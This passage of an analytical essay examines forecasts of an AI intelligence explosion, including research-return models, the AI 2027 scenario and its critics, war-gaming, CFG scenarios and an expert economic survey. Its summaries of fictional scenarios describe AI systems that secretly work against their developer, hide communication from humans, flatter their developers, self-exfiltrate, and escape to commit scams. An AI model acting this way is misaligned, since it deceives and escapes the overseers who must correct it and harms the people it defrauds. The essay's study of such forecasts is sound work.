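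Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how close. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation has three steps:

1. From past data, they take it that research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both tripled each year. A doubling of research effort therefore yields about one doubling of efficiency.
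2. Each doubling of efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research productivity. That requires a gain of about 15% per point.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, well short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return would be even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the return to rise as models improve.

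The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year rather than threefold. Using that figure in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the reported gain of 9% would exceed. They describe their result as a rough calculation, and it is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for judging whether an acceleration has begun. It also leaves out growth in computing power, which AI revenue helps fund and which could speed up progress even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself.

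Tadepalli criticises the standard model for treating all research ability as one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

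Tadepalli calculates a return for capability and another for efficiency, with 1 as the threshold. His estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for each runs from well below 1 to well above it. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't a probability, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. It is more informative that the result depends heavily on efficiency progress. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

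The capability figure may be too generous. Tadepalli infers the distribution of research tasks from 96 tasks in METR's time-horizon tests, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would take over more than 90% of today's remaining human research work within a year. That seems too fast if real research involves more unclear goals and slow feedback than METR's tasks do. His model also omits computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It treats AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, which probably makes an explosion look harder.

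These calculations use different methods, but their central estimates of the return to research are very close to the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1, and Tadepalli's efficiency measure gives 1.07. Even the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range, 1.2, isn't far above the line. Ord argues that rough measurements are least useful in this region, because small differences there separate an explosion from a slowdown. He adds that a return above 1 over some period doesn't prove an explosion is under way, since the return may not stay above 1.

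### Why a slow takeoff would still feel abrupt

AI research could accelerate without economic growth accelerating at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that most businesses need. AI might improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where programs can check its work automatically, while making ordinary progress elsewhere.

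The best-known definition of a slow takeoff is economic. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected this to happen because he thought very useful AI would arrive and start changing the economy before overwhelmingly powerful AI existed. A slow takeoff in his sense would therefore start to change the world earlier than a fast one.

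An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. At its recent rate of roughly 3%, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Under Christiano's slow takeoff, a government elected at the start of the four-year doubling would plan its budgets, schools and power stations for an economy perhaps an eighth larger, and finish its term in one twice the size.

His criterion also does not limit how fast the economy grows after the four-year doubling. If output followed the equation above with *e* = 0.5, a doubling that took four years would be followed by doublings of about 2.8, 2, 1.4 and then 1 year. The economy would grow 32-fold in just over eleven years, and this would still count as slow. The four-year doubling would give people some warning, but only if they recognised it as the start of faster growth and not as an unusually good boom.

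### The model behind *AI 2027*

Modelling choices like these led to a public dispute over *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. Its accompanying model extrapolated the growth of time horizons to estimate when AI would match the best programmers. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique arguing that neither the data nor the reasoning given for this curve justified it, and that the curve mathematically guaranteed an infinite horizon within a few years.

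The arithmetic supports the second complaint. If the horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. The horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one hour or one second, so what AI can do today hardly affects the forecast date.

Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, accepted some of the corrections but defended the idea of accelerating growth. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them at everything would have an effectively unlimited horizon, and steady doubling would never reach one. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when, or that 10% is the right figure. Ord's analysis weakens the argument further, because an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would mean only that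 an AI system does that kind of task with perfect reliability. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

The timelines model also had less influence on the story than many readers assumed. Kokotajlo has explained that the authors wrote the scenario and its supporting research in parallel over several months. They first chose 2027 because it was his median estimate for AGI, which he based on general arguments about training AI agents and a very crude early version of one of the models. The finished timelines model served mostly as a "sanity check". Together with other new evidence, it moved his median to 2028, which the authors disclosed in a footnote. They considered shifting the story by a year but decided against it because it would take extra work without changing the story's implications. Other calculations mattered more, because the authors took their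 projections of computing power directly from a model, and their work on takeoff helped determine the scenario's milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each one.

Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. The model could therefore have ruled the date out, but it wasn't the reason for choosing it. Titotal's critique weakens the claim that careful modelling pointed to 2027 more than it weakens the scenario itself, because the date rested mainly on Kokotajlo's judgement. The group's published view has also changed since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title describes the intelligence explosion as looking set to happen "in 2027 After All".

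## How written scenarios and role-play exercises depict the jump

Someone writing a scenario forecast has to decide what people do when AI research speeds up, including who knows about it and who tells the president, and what happens to ordinary jobs. A growth model can show a tenfold speedup without these details. Daniel Kokotajlo first tried to write a scenario forecast for AI in 2021, and he stopped at the point where the jump began.

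### The chapter Kokotajlo deleted

Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* grew out of an online workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank where he had worked. The organisers set a timer and everyone wrote a story about the future. He told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that many participants wrote ordinary fiction, such as a day in 2035 for a woman with an AI husband, while he and some others began in the present and dated each event. A dated timeline is harder to write because the writer has to explain how the world gets from one year to the next, whereas a story set in 2035 can leave out the years in between.

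Kokotajlo spent about two months of half-time work turning his timeline into the published post. He meant it to run through AGI and superintelligence, but he told the podcaster Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, "I basically chickened out when I got to 2027". By then, AI in the story was starting to automate its own improvement, and he found the result so confusing and uncertain that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

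This resembles Vinge's opaque wall, but Vinge's argument doesn't fully explain it. Vinge thought prediction would fail once smarter minds made the decisions, but Kokotajlo ran into trouble as soon as the automation loop got going, when people could still have been making most of them. Fast change with many interacting parts was apparently enough to make prediction difficult. Because of the deletion, the post covers only the years before the jump, so however accurate it proved to be, it provides little evidence about whether anyone can forecast the jump itself.

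### Writing forward from the present

Kokotajlo's second attempt was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an exceptional record; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander.

AI 2027 was written in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025. After reaching an ending, the team discarded the whole story and wrote it again. When they got to the hardest part of 2027, they stopped writing and ran war games to see what people in the main roles might do. They considered copying down the events of one game, but decided to write their own account and borrow ideas from several. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario.

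More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft that became the published version, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and technical AI work. Alexander then spent a couple of months rewriting the text to make it more engaging, while his colleagues worked through the comments. Kokotajlo says the rewriting changed how the story was told, but its events remained the authors' best guess.

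Alexander told Patel that his group wanted to supply the "transitional fossils" between today's chatbots and superintelligence, so that the later events would seem to follow from the earlier ones. This helps readers who would otherwise dismiss the conclusion as absurd, but it also favours futures that change gradually. When the group ran a contest for rival scenarios, it received about 15 entries, most of them poor. Kokotajlo marked one down because everything stayed normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over, though he conceded that this might happen. If writers and judges prefer stories in which each event clearly leads to the next, they'll tend to leave out the most abrupt possibilities, whether or not those are the least likely.

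### Nine months in 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It measures OpenBrain's pace with a research-speed multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take as well as the time researchers spend thinking.

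| Date in the story | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-defined coding problems but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, better, faster and cheaper than the best human | 4 |
| June 2027 | About 250,000 copies of Agent-3 do most of OpenBrain's research | 10 |
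| August 2027 | AI surpasses the best humans at every part of AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at about 50 times human speed | 50 |

In the darker of the story's two endings, an AI vastly better than any human researcher arrives in November and superintelligence in December, nine months after the superhuman coder.

The multipliers imply that most of the progress comes at the end. If each one applied until the next came into force, OpenBrain would make a little over nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress between January and the end of September, with two thirds of it in August and September.

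This is less extreme than it sounds, for two reasons. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which the authors credit with about half of all AI progress, so the tenfold figure for June means only about a fivefold speed-up overall. It also describes how fast researchers use up the available discoveries, not how many there are. In the authors' example, human researchers halve the cost of training a certain model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if human research would have run into hard limits after five to ten years, the AI researchers would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

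The story also includes the bottlenecks that economists stress. In March OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its research goes only four times as fast because coding is just one part of the work. By September it has 50% more copies, each thinking less than twice as fast as before. This is about two and a half times as much AI labour, yet the research speedup has grown more than twelvefold. Most of the increase must therefore come from AI getting better at deciding which experiments are worth running, which the story calls "research taste" and which is much harder to extrapolate than coding.

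### How the news travels

The jump is exhausting for people inside OpenBrain. By June most of the human staff have nothing useful to contribute, though some don't realise it and get in the way. The best researchers still suggest ideas, but the AI often replies that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. These researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress.

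People elsewhere learn about this late. By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but most politicians, academics and journalists still underestimate the pace, partly because few of them have access to the newest systems and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper model and announces that it has reached AGI. White House officials understand what is happening only in August. Earlier, when AI only doubled or tripled the speed of research, they could think of it as something like a good personal assistant.

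In *AI 2027*, the public finds out about Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. By then the system is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that it is secretly working against the company. To the newspaper's readers, the jump seems to happen in one morning, because OpenBrain had kept its best models to itself.

A committee of company executives and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, knowing that China is only two months behind. The scenario splits here into one ending where they race on and another where they slow down and humans keep control. The authors wrote the race first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, then added the slowdown to show how things might go better from roughly the same start.

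### Where the trend lines stop

The forecast in AI 2027 becomes more uncertain after the end of 2026. Until then it relies heavily on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI research done by AI starts to change those trends, and the authors have to guess by how much. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The authors think it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

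The second is October 2027, when AI systems more capable than most human experts begin to pursue strategies of their own. *AI 2027* compares predicting those strategies to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Yudkowsky illustrated the same problem with Kasparov, and his solution was to predict the winner and leave out the moves. *AI 2027* rejects that option. It argues that the project would have lost much of its value if it had simply stated that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way to win, because having to supply details helped the writers understand the situation better. The scenario therefore includes specific moves, though the writers had little reason to expect these particular ones.

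The prose of *AI 2027* gives few signs of the shift from extrapolating data to guessing. In July 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has a net approval rating of −35%, and 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend. These numbers look as precise as the scenario's forecasts of computing power, but those forecasts drew on years of data, while no polling data exists for a fictional company.

Politics is the least supported part of the scenario. Sun pointed out to Kokotajlo that it was published with detailed forecasts of computing power and takeoff speed but nothing similar for politics. Kokotajlo replied that his team had asked people at Washington think tanks and in Congress what was likely, that nobody knew, and that the team had made its best guess. An early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, which it never did. This weakness matters because the scenario's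 largest fork depends on a political decision by the committee, and the models can help estimate when the committee would have to choose but can't predict its choice.

Kokotajlo admits that the exact story has an extremely small chance of coming true, since every added detail makes it less likely. He expects broad similarities between the scenario and reality, and thinks people learn from writing scenarios even when the details are wrong.

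### Ideas that came from writing the next year

While writing *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo had to ask what would happen once large numbers of people talked to chatbots. He realised that they would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions, and that companies would have to decide what the answers should be. If a company trained its chatbot to give a dull official line, users would complain that it was boring and demand more personality, and the company would have to decide again. He called this part of the post "chatbot class consciousness", and told Sun that he wouldn't have thought about it if he hadn't been working through the future year by year.

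A later, unpublished scenario that he wrote at OpenAI led him to think that a company finds regulation a nuisance while it can still win, but has good reason to demand safety rules and transparency once a rival has started an intelligence explosion. This idea carried over into *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's competitors call for immediate regulation in July 2027 but are too late to get it.

His favourite discovery came from a war game in which some players asked whether their very capable AI systems could design a lie detector that worked on people. The other players agreed that this seemed possible, and an arms-control treaty that had looked hopeless became practical. Such treaties usually run into the problem that neither side can tell whether the other is cheating. With a reliable lie detector, each country could question the other's leaders every day about whether they knew of any violation,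 so anyone who wanted to cheat would have to do it without the chain of command noticing.

The president in the game then used the same device to test the loyalty of people around him. Many turned out to be disloyal, and a coup and then a countercoup followed. So one invention almost immediately made peace between countries easier and government within a country less stable.

None of this shows that such a lie detector is possible. If people's brains and bodies don't reliably reveal when they are lying, neither chain of events follows. But the game did expose an assumption, since someone who estimated the chance of a treaty in 2027 from past negotiations would have taken the verification problem for granted. A forecaster can't use the game to decide how far to adjust that estimate, because the players didn't know how likely the invention was either.

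The exercise also works at a much smaller scale. Kokotajlo has run sessions in which each participant writes a scenario in three hours and tapes it to a wall, where the scenarios are arranged from the fastest future to the slowest. Two people who thought they disagreed about everything may find that their stories match for three years and then diverge at one event, which shows them what they disagree about and roughly when they'll find out who was right.

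### Scenarios with and without a jump

Other scenario writers have depicted the same period very differently. Kokotajlo particularly admires Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, which covers technology, politics and ordinary life period by period. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in *The future of AI* in 2025. They range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and each has two endings.

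| Scenario | Is there a jump? | Trigger | Duration | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Only in the deleted chapter | AI begins to automate its own improvement | Left unwritten | The AI field and people who use chatbots |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | AI takes over coding, then research | March to December 2027 | OpenBrain, the White House and China's leaders |
| *A History of the Future* | In AI research, but less in society | AI systems do AI research from about 2028 | Effects spread through the 2030s | Engineers, political elites and ordinary people |
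| CFG: Plateau | No, though one ending has a sudden wave of cyberattacks | A group removes the safeguards from a freely available model | A few months from December 2027 | AI companies, small developers and Europe |
| CFG: Big AI | No | AI agents gradually become reliable | 2025 to 2028 | Large companies, their users and regulators |
| CFG: Diplomacy | Mainly in politics | An AI agent escapes and steals money | Weeks | Governments and safety institutes |
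| CFG: Arms race | Rapid military progress | The United States and China pool national resources | 2026 to 2028 | Washington and Beijing, with Europe caught between them |
| CFG: Take-off | Yes | AI systems take over their own development | Mid-2026 to 2030 | AI companies first, then everyone else |

Laine's scenario depicts an intelligence explosion in AI research without a similarly sudden change in the wider economy. AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed, but they still have to run slow and expensive experiments, and humans still make the main strategic decisions in companies and governments. The economy grows about 5% a year at a stage when readers of *AI 2027* would expect factories to be multiplying. The scenario reflects one side of the dispute over bottlenecks. Someone who thinks that AI would soon learn to run companies and design much faster industrial machinery will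 find the slow pace of change in Laine's 2030s implausible.

The jump in CFG's Take-off scenario takes two or three years, compared with nine months in Kokotajlo's. By mid-2026 AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic work, although a shortage of computing power limits the overall speed-up to 1.5 times. AI systems do nearly all of the leading companies' research by the summer of 2028, and companies release superintelligent agents around the start of 2029. By 2030 AI is running entire organisations, and the humans nominally in charge mostly approve what it recommends.

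The two stories are otherwise similar. In both, researchers propose ideas and learn that the AI has already tested them, AI systems communicate in a compressed form that humans can't read, and the models learn to tell their developers what they want to hear. These similarities are weaker evidence than they would be if the two groups had worked independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the outside experts who advised CFG, and CFG used the computing forecasts from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own, so the two groups are likely to share blind spots.

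### Choosing which futures to write

Unlike Kokotajlo's group, which started from the present, CFG started from a list of 25 factors that might shape the future of AI. It reduced these to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, or whether many countries sign a binding safety agreement. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten basic stories, which it then revised with help from 20 experts.

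A systematic method like this makes it less likely that everyone will fix on one vivid future, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of futures. For instance, CFG left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. The team didn't consider these worlds unlikely, but thought stories about misuse would be more useful to policymakers. CFG also deliberately gave no probabilities, so the share of its scenarios that contain a jump is not an estimate of the chance of one.

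CFG also considered a "discontinuous take-off", which it defined as a company going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of its nine questions because it thought the main effect would be to raise the chance that the AI had the wrong goals. The set therefore lacks the most abrupt version of the jump, which is the one people find hardest to imagine. CFG's reasoning seems to underrate the importance of time. In its own Diplomacy scenario, governments that badly want to act need until early 2028 to hold a summit about an incident in late 2027. A takeoff that lasted less than a month might be over before they could meet.

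### What other players add

A lone author has to invent everyone's reactions and can easily make people behave as the plot requires. In a tabletop exercise, each player wants to succeed in their role. A player whose country is losing the race will look for a treaty, a theft or an act of sabotage that the author never considered. The lie detector came about this way, because some players needed to solve a problem that a writer could have left unsolved.

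The best-documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, in which people play the leaders of governments and AI companies and decide what to research, what to release and whom to trust. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Races between the players made the world less stable, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could completely change a game's direction.

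The fragile agreements are the most instructive of these results. Players both cooperated and competed, signing deals and then worrying about whether the others would keep them, whereas someone writing a scenario alone might assume that leaders do only one or the other. The finding that races are destabilising is less surprising, since the players are rivals with powerful technology who are asked to look after their own interests. Repeating a game 43 times can show that a pattern is common under its rules, but it can't show that the rules are realistic.

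Players also differ from the people they represent. They have a few hours instead of months, they know the session is about dangerous AI, and nobody will lose a real election or war because of what they do. They may therefore notice dangers sooner than a busy minister would, and take risks that a minister wouldn't. Kokotajlo's group also chose which ideas from the games to use, so the published scenario includes only the player reactions that the group found convincing.

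### Whether people would sleepwalk into it

Critics of disaster forecasts often complain that nobody in them tries hard enough to prevent the disaster. In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert named this error "sleepwalk bias". Forecasters who make it underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome once they see it coming. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to let a revolution happen. Others predicted chaos from the millennium bug, a fault that threatened computers at the start of 2000, but engineers spent years fixing it.

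A related fault is to change one thing enormously and leave the rest of society as it was. A writer might put superintelligent machines in every office but keep the same political parties, school timetable and career ladder. Such a future is inconsistent, because the machines would have changed those things too. The mistake is easy to make because inventing the machine takes much less imagination than working out how everyone adjusts to it.

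*AI 2027* mostly avoids the second fault, because people in its scenario react to what is happening. China's leaders bring their country's AI research under state control, spies steal Agent-2, and the American president retaliates with cyberattacks. Ten thousand people protest in Washington. Officials draw up plans to seize other companies' data centres, to bomb Chinese ones and to negotiate a treaty. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

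The charge of sleepwalk bias is harder to dismiss, because the reactions that speed up the race succeed while those that might stop it fail. The rival companies ask for regulation too late, China's attempts to discuss arms control lead nowhere, and Congress doesn't issue subpoenas until October. AI 2027 gives reasons for this: OpenBrain hides its best systems, the White House fears losing to China more than it fears AI, and everything happens within a few months. Each reason is plausible, but they all work against stopping the race, and the war games showed that a single invention could have made a treaty workable.

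Much of the disagreement depends on speed. If the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence took five times as long as the scenario's nine months, which the authors consider plausible, it would last almost four years. That is enough time for a presidential election, several rounds of legislation and multiple public scandals. Schubert's examples involve dangers that people could see for years, so his argument is a strong objection to a slow scenario in which everyone remains passive, but a weaker one to a scenario that ends before most people have heard of Agent-4.

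CFG gives prevention a larger role. In its Diplomacy scenario, researchers warn in 2026 that an AI model nearly copied itself to an outside server, but policymakers pay little attention. In late 2027 an AI agent called Nova escapes and makes about $140,000 through scams and small thefts before the authorities shut it down. The sum is trivial for a large company, but the public is horrified. The president asks American companies to pause new releases, and governments agree to fund joint safety research. One ending leads to an international licensing system. In the other, distrust between the United States and China weakens the agreement until both start using their restricted systems again for fear of falling behind.

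### When attitudes change faster than technology

Nova's escape also illustrates a problem with gradual scenarios. Public opinion can stay the same for years and then change within weeks. In early 2020, governments closed schools and borders, which few people had imagined in January. A writer who expects AI to improve steadily may assume that people's attitudes will also change steadily, or hardly at all. The scenario might then get every AI model right and still miss the most abrupt change of the decade, because that change was in people's attitudes.

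CFG's stories contain several such shifts. After the Nova incident, a small group of people who refuse to use AI grows into a movement of millions, with its own tech-free gatherings and shops that guarantee human service. In the happier ending of Take-off, children grow up thinking of AI systems as creatures, and some countries give them formal rights. These changes had only a minor place in the method behind the stories, however. CFG considered a public backlash, which it defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It left this out of its nine main questions because a backlash acts through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty. For much the same reason, it left out the possibility that a majority of Americans would believe AI is conscious.

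That is tidy, but it counts attitudes only when they affect something already on the list. People who thought their AI companion was conscious might object to its owner deleting it, changing its personality or making it work all night, and those objections could matter even without a treaty. Kokotajlo's 2021 speculation about chatbots' feelings was an early attempt to explore this possibility. *AI 2027* does less with it. In its scenario, one American in ten has a close friend who is an AI by July 2027, but these friendships have no political effect over the next three months, as the government debates whether to switch off the world's most advanced system.

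Tabletop exercises don't easily fill this gap. A dozen players can represent presidents, generals and chief executives, who make a few deliberate decisions, but no player can act out a change in public attitudes, which comes from millions of people watching one another. The person running the game has to guess, as a lone author would, whether the public turns against AI or embraces it, and then announce the result to the players.

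## What experts forecast when told the jump has happened

Scenario writers and players invent how people react to a jump. Researchers can also ask many people separately to assume a jump has happened and forecast its effects in numbers. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels of AI capability in 2030 to economists and others, and asked how fast the US economy would grow and how many people would work in each case. For the most advanced AI, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, about one percentage point more than in 2025.

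### Who answered, and what they were told

Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Kuusela at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected usable answers from five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Karger and Kuusela usually treat the company and policy groups as a single group of 52 AI experts.

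The experts spent an average of eight hours on the survey, earned $100 an hour, and could win prizes for the best written explanations. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, about 3%, finished it. The economists who took part were younger, more European and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the pool of well-known economists. Karger and Kuusela's team reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but this changed the results little. Reweighting can't correct for other ways in which people willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may differ from those who aren't.

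Each scenario covered several kinds of ability:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Research that took years takes months or even days |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do half of those that take a person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take five days | AI surpasses every freelance engineer |
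| Robots | Some can unload a dishwasher in some homes | They do dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere humans can | They can help in any home or factory in the world |

In the rapid scenario, AI also surpasses all paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents. It can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the book's contract.

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and as reliably as humans do today. Respondents could still assume that people would be slow to use AI. According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people had adopted it, and regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration might delay adoption.

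### A postwar boom, with fewer workers

Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The AI experts' averages were within about two points of these. The two groups disagreed more about what would follow than about how good AI would be by 2030.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 if progress is rapid |
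|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 54.6% |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 57.7% |

The first column of numbers shows averages, and the others show medians. The brackets show the median low and high estimates. Each respondent gave a 10% chance that the actual value would be below their low estimate and a 10% chance that it would be above their high estimate.

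An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. At 30% it would double in under three years and grow about 190-fold in 20. In 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson discussed growth of around 30% as a possible result of advanced AI, but every group's median forecast is far below that.

The economists still expect a large change by ordinary standards. American growth averaged about 4% during the boom of 1951 to 1973, but the population was growing faster then, so growth per person in the rapid scenario could be higher than in the boom. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. It was last below 60% for a whole year in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid work. The economists expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen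 in 1939. Yet they forecast unemployment of only 6%, because most of the people who lose work in their forecasts seem to leave the labour force, and the unemployment rate doesn't count them.

Part of this fall is due to an ageing population, which would reduce participation anyway. The economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 4.2 points lower, or roughly 10 million fewer people, if it is rapid.

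The same comparison shows how much growth economists attribute to better AI. Their median forecast for the slow scenario is 2.0% growth a year, so by 2050 the economy would be about 40% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. The typical household would gain much less, with an inflation-adjusted income of $100,000 in the rapid scenario and about $92,000 in the slow one. AI experts expect faster growth than economists do but a lower typical income, $95,000, because they think more of the gains would go to the owners of capital.

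AI experts disagree more than economists about growth in the rapid scenario. The middle half of economists gave central growth forecasts between 3.0% and 4.5% for the late 2040s. For AI experts, the same range runs from 3.1% to 10%, so about a quarter of them expect growth of 10% or more. Economists are less sure about labor force participation. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probabilities and found about a 14% chance that participation would fall below 45% in the rapid scenario. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, and a government that planned only for the median would be unprepared for it.

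### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought the forecasters mostly agreed about adoption and how well AI could replace human services, but expected AI with very different capabilities. For example, Daron Acemoglu assumes modest near-term systems when he estimates that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while economists who derive explosive growth assume AI that can automate both production and research.

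Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely they spread. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, then separated what people believed about the scenarios from what they believed about the economy within each scenario. They also separated disagreement between forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty. For economists, the shares are:

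| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the economy, given a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In both columns, forecasters disagree far more about the economy than about AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted a summary of this result that attributes about 5% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure is too high, because nearly all of the 5% is individual forecasters' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement between them accounts for only 0.3%.

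However, the result depends on how much respondents expect growth to differ between the scenarios. With two scenarios, the variance that comes from not knowing which will happen is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is the chance of rapid progress and *d* is the gap in expected growth. For the economists, *p* is 0.14 and *d* is about one percentage point, which gives 0.12, or about 5% of a total variance of 2.2. If they had expected growth of 30% in the rapid scenario and changed nothing else, *d* would be about 27 points and the share would be about 98%.

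Disagreement about AI matters little in this survey because most respondents think even very advanced AI would change growth only slightly. Cunningham's claim can still be true of the wider debate, which includes people who expect AI to multiply growth. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have pictured different AI when they read the rapid scenario, so some apparent disagreement about economics may really be about AI, though they think this effect is small.

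A shorter version of the survey, given to the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel in February 2026, had similar results. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, and the median AI expert gave it 23% rather than 15%. People may have begun to expect faster progress, or the difference may only be due to the panels having different members. Growth forecasts differed much less. If progress was rapid, economists on the panel expected 4.0% growth in the late 2040s and AI experts expected 6.0%. The panel also included 51 computer scientists, whose median forecast was 5.5% growth and only 50% participation.

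### Signs that respondents didn't follow the premise through

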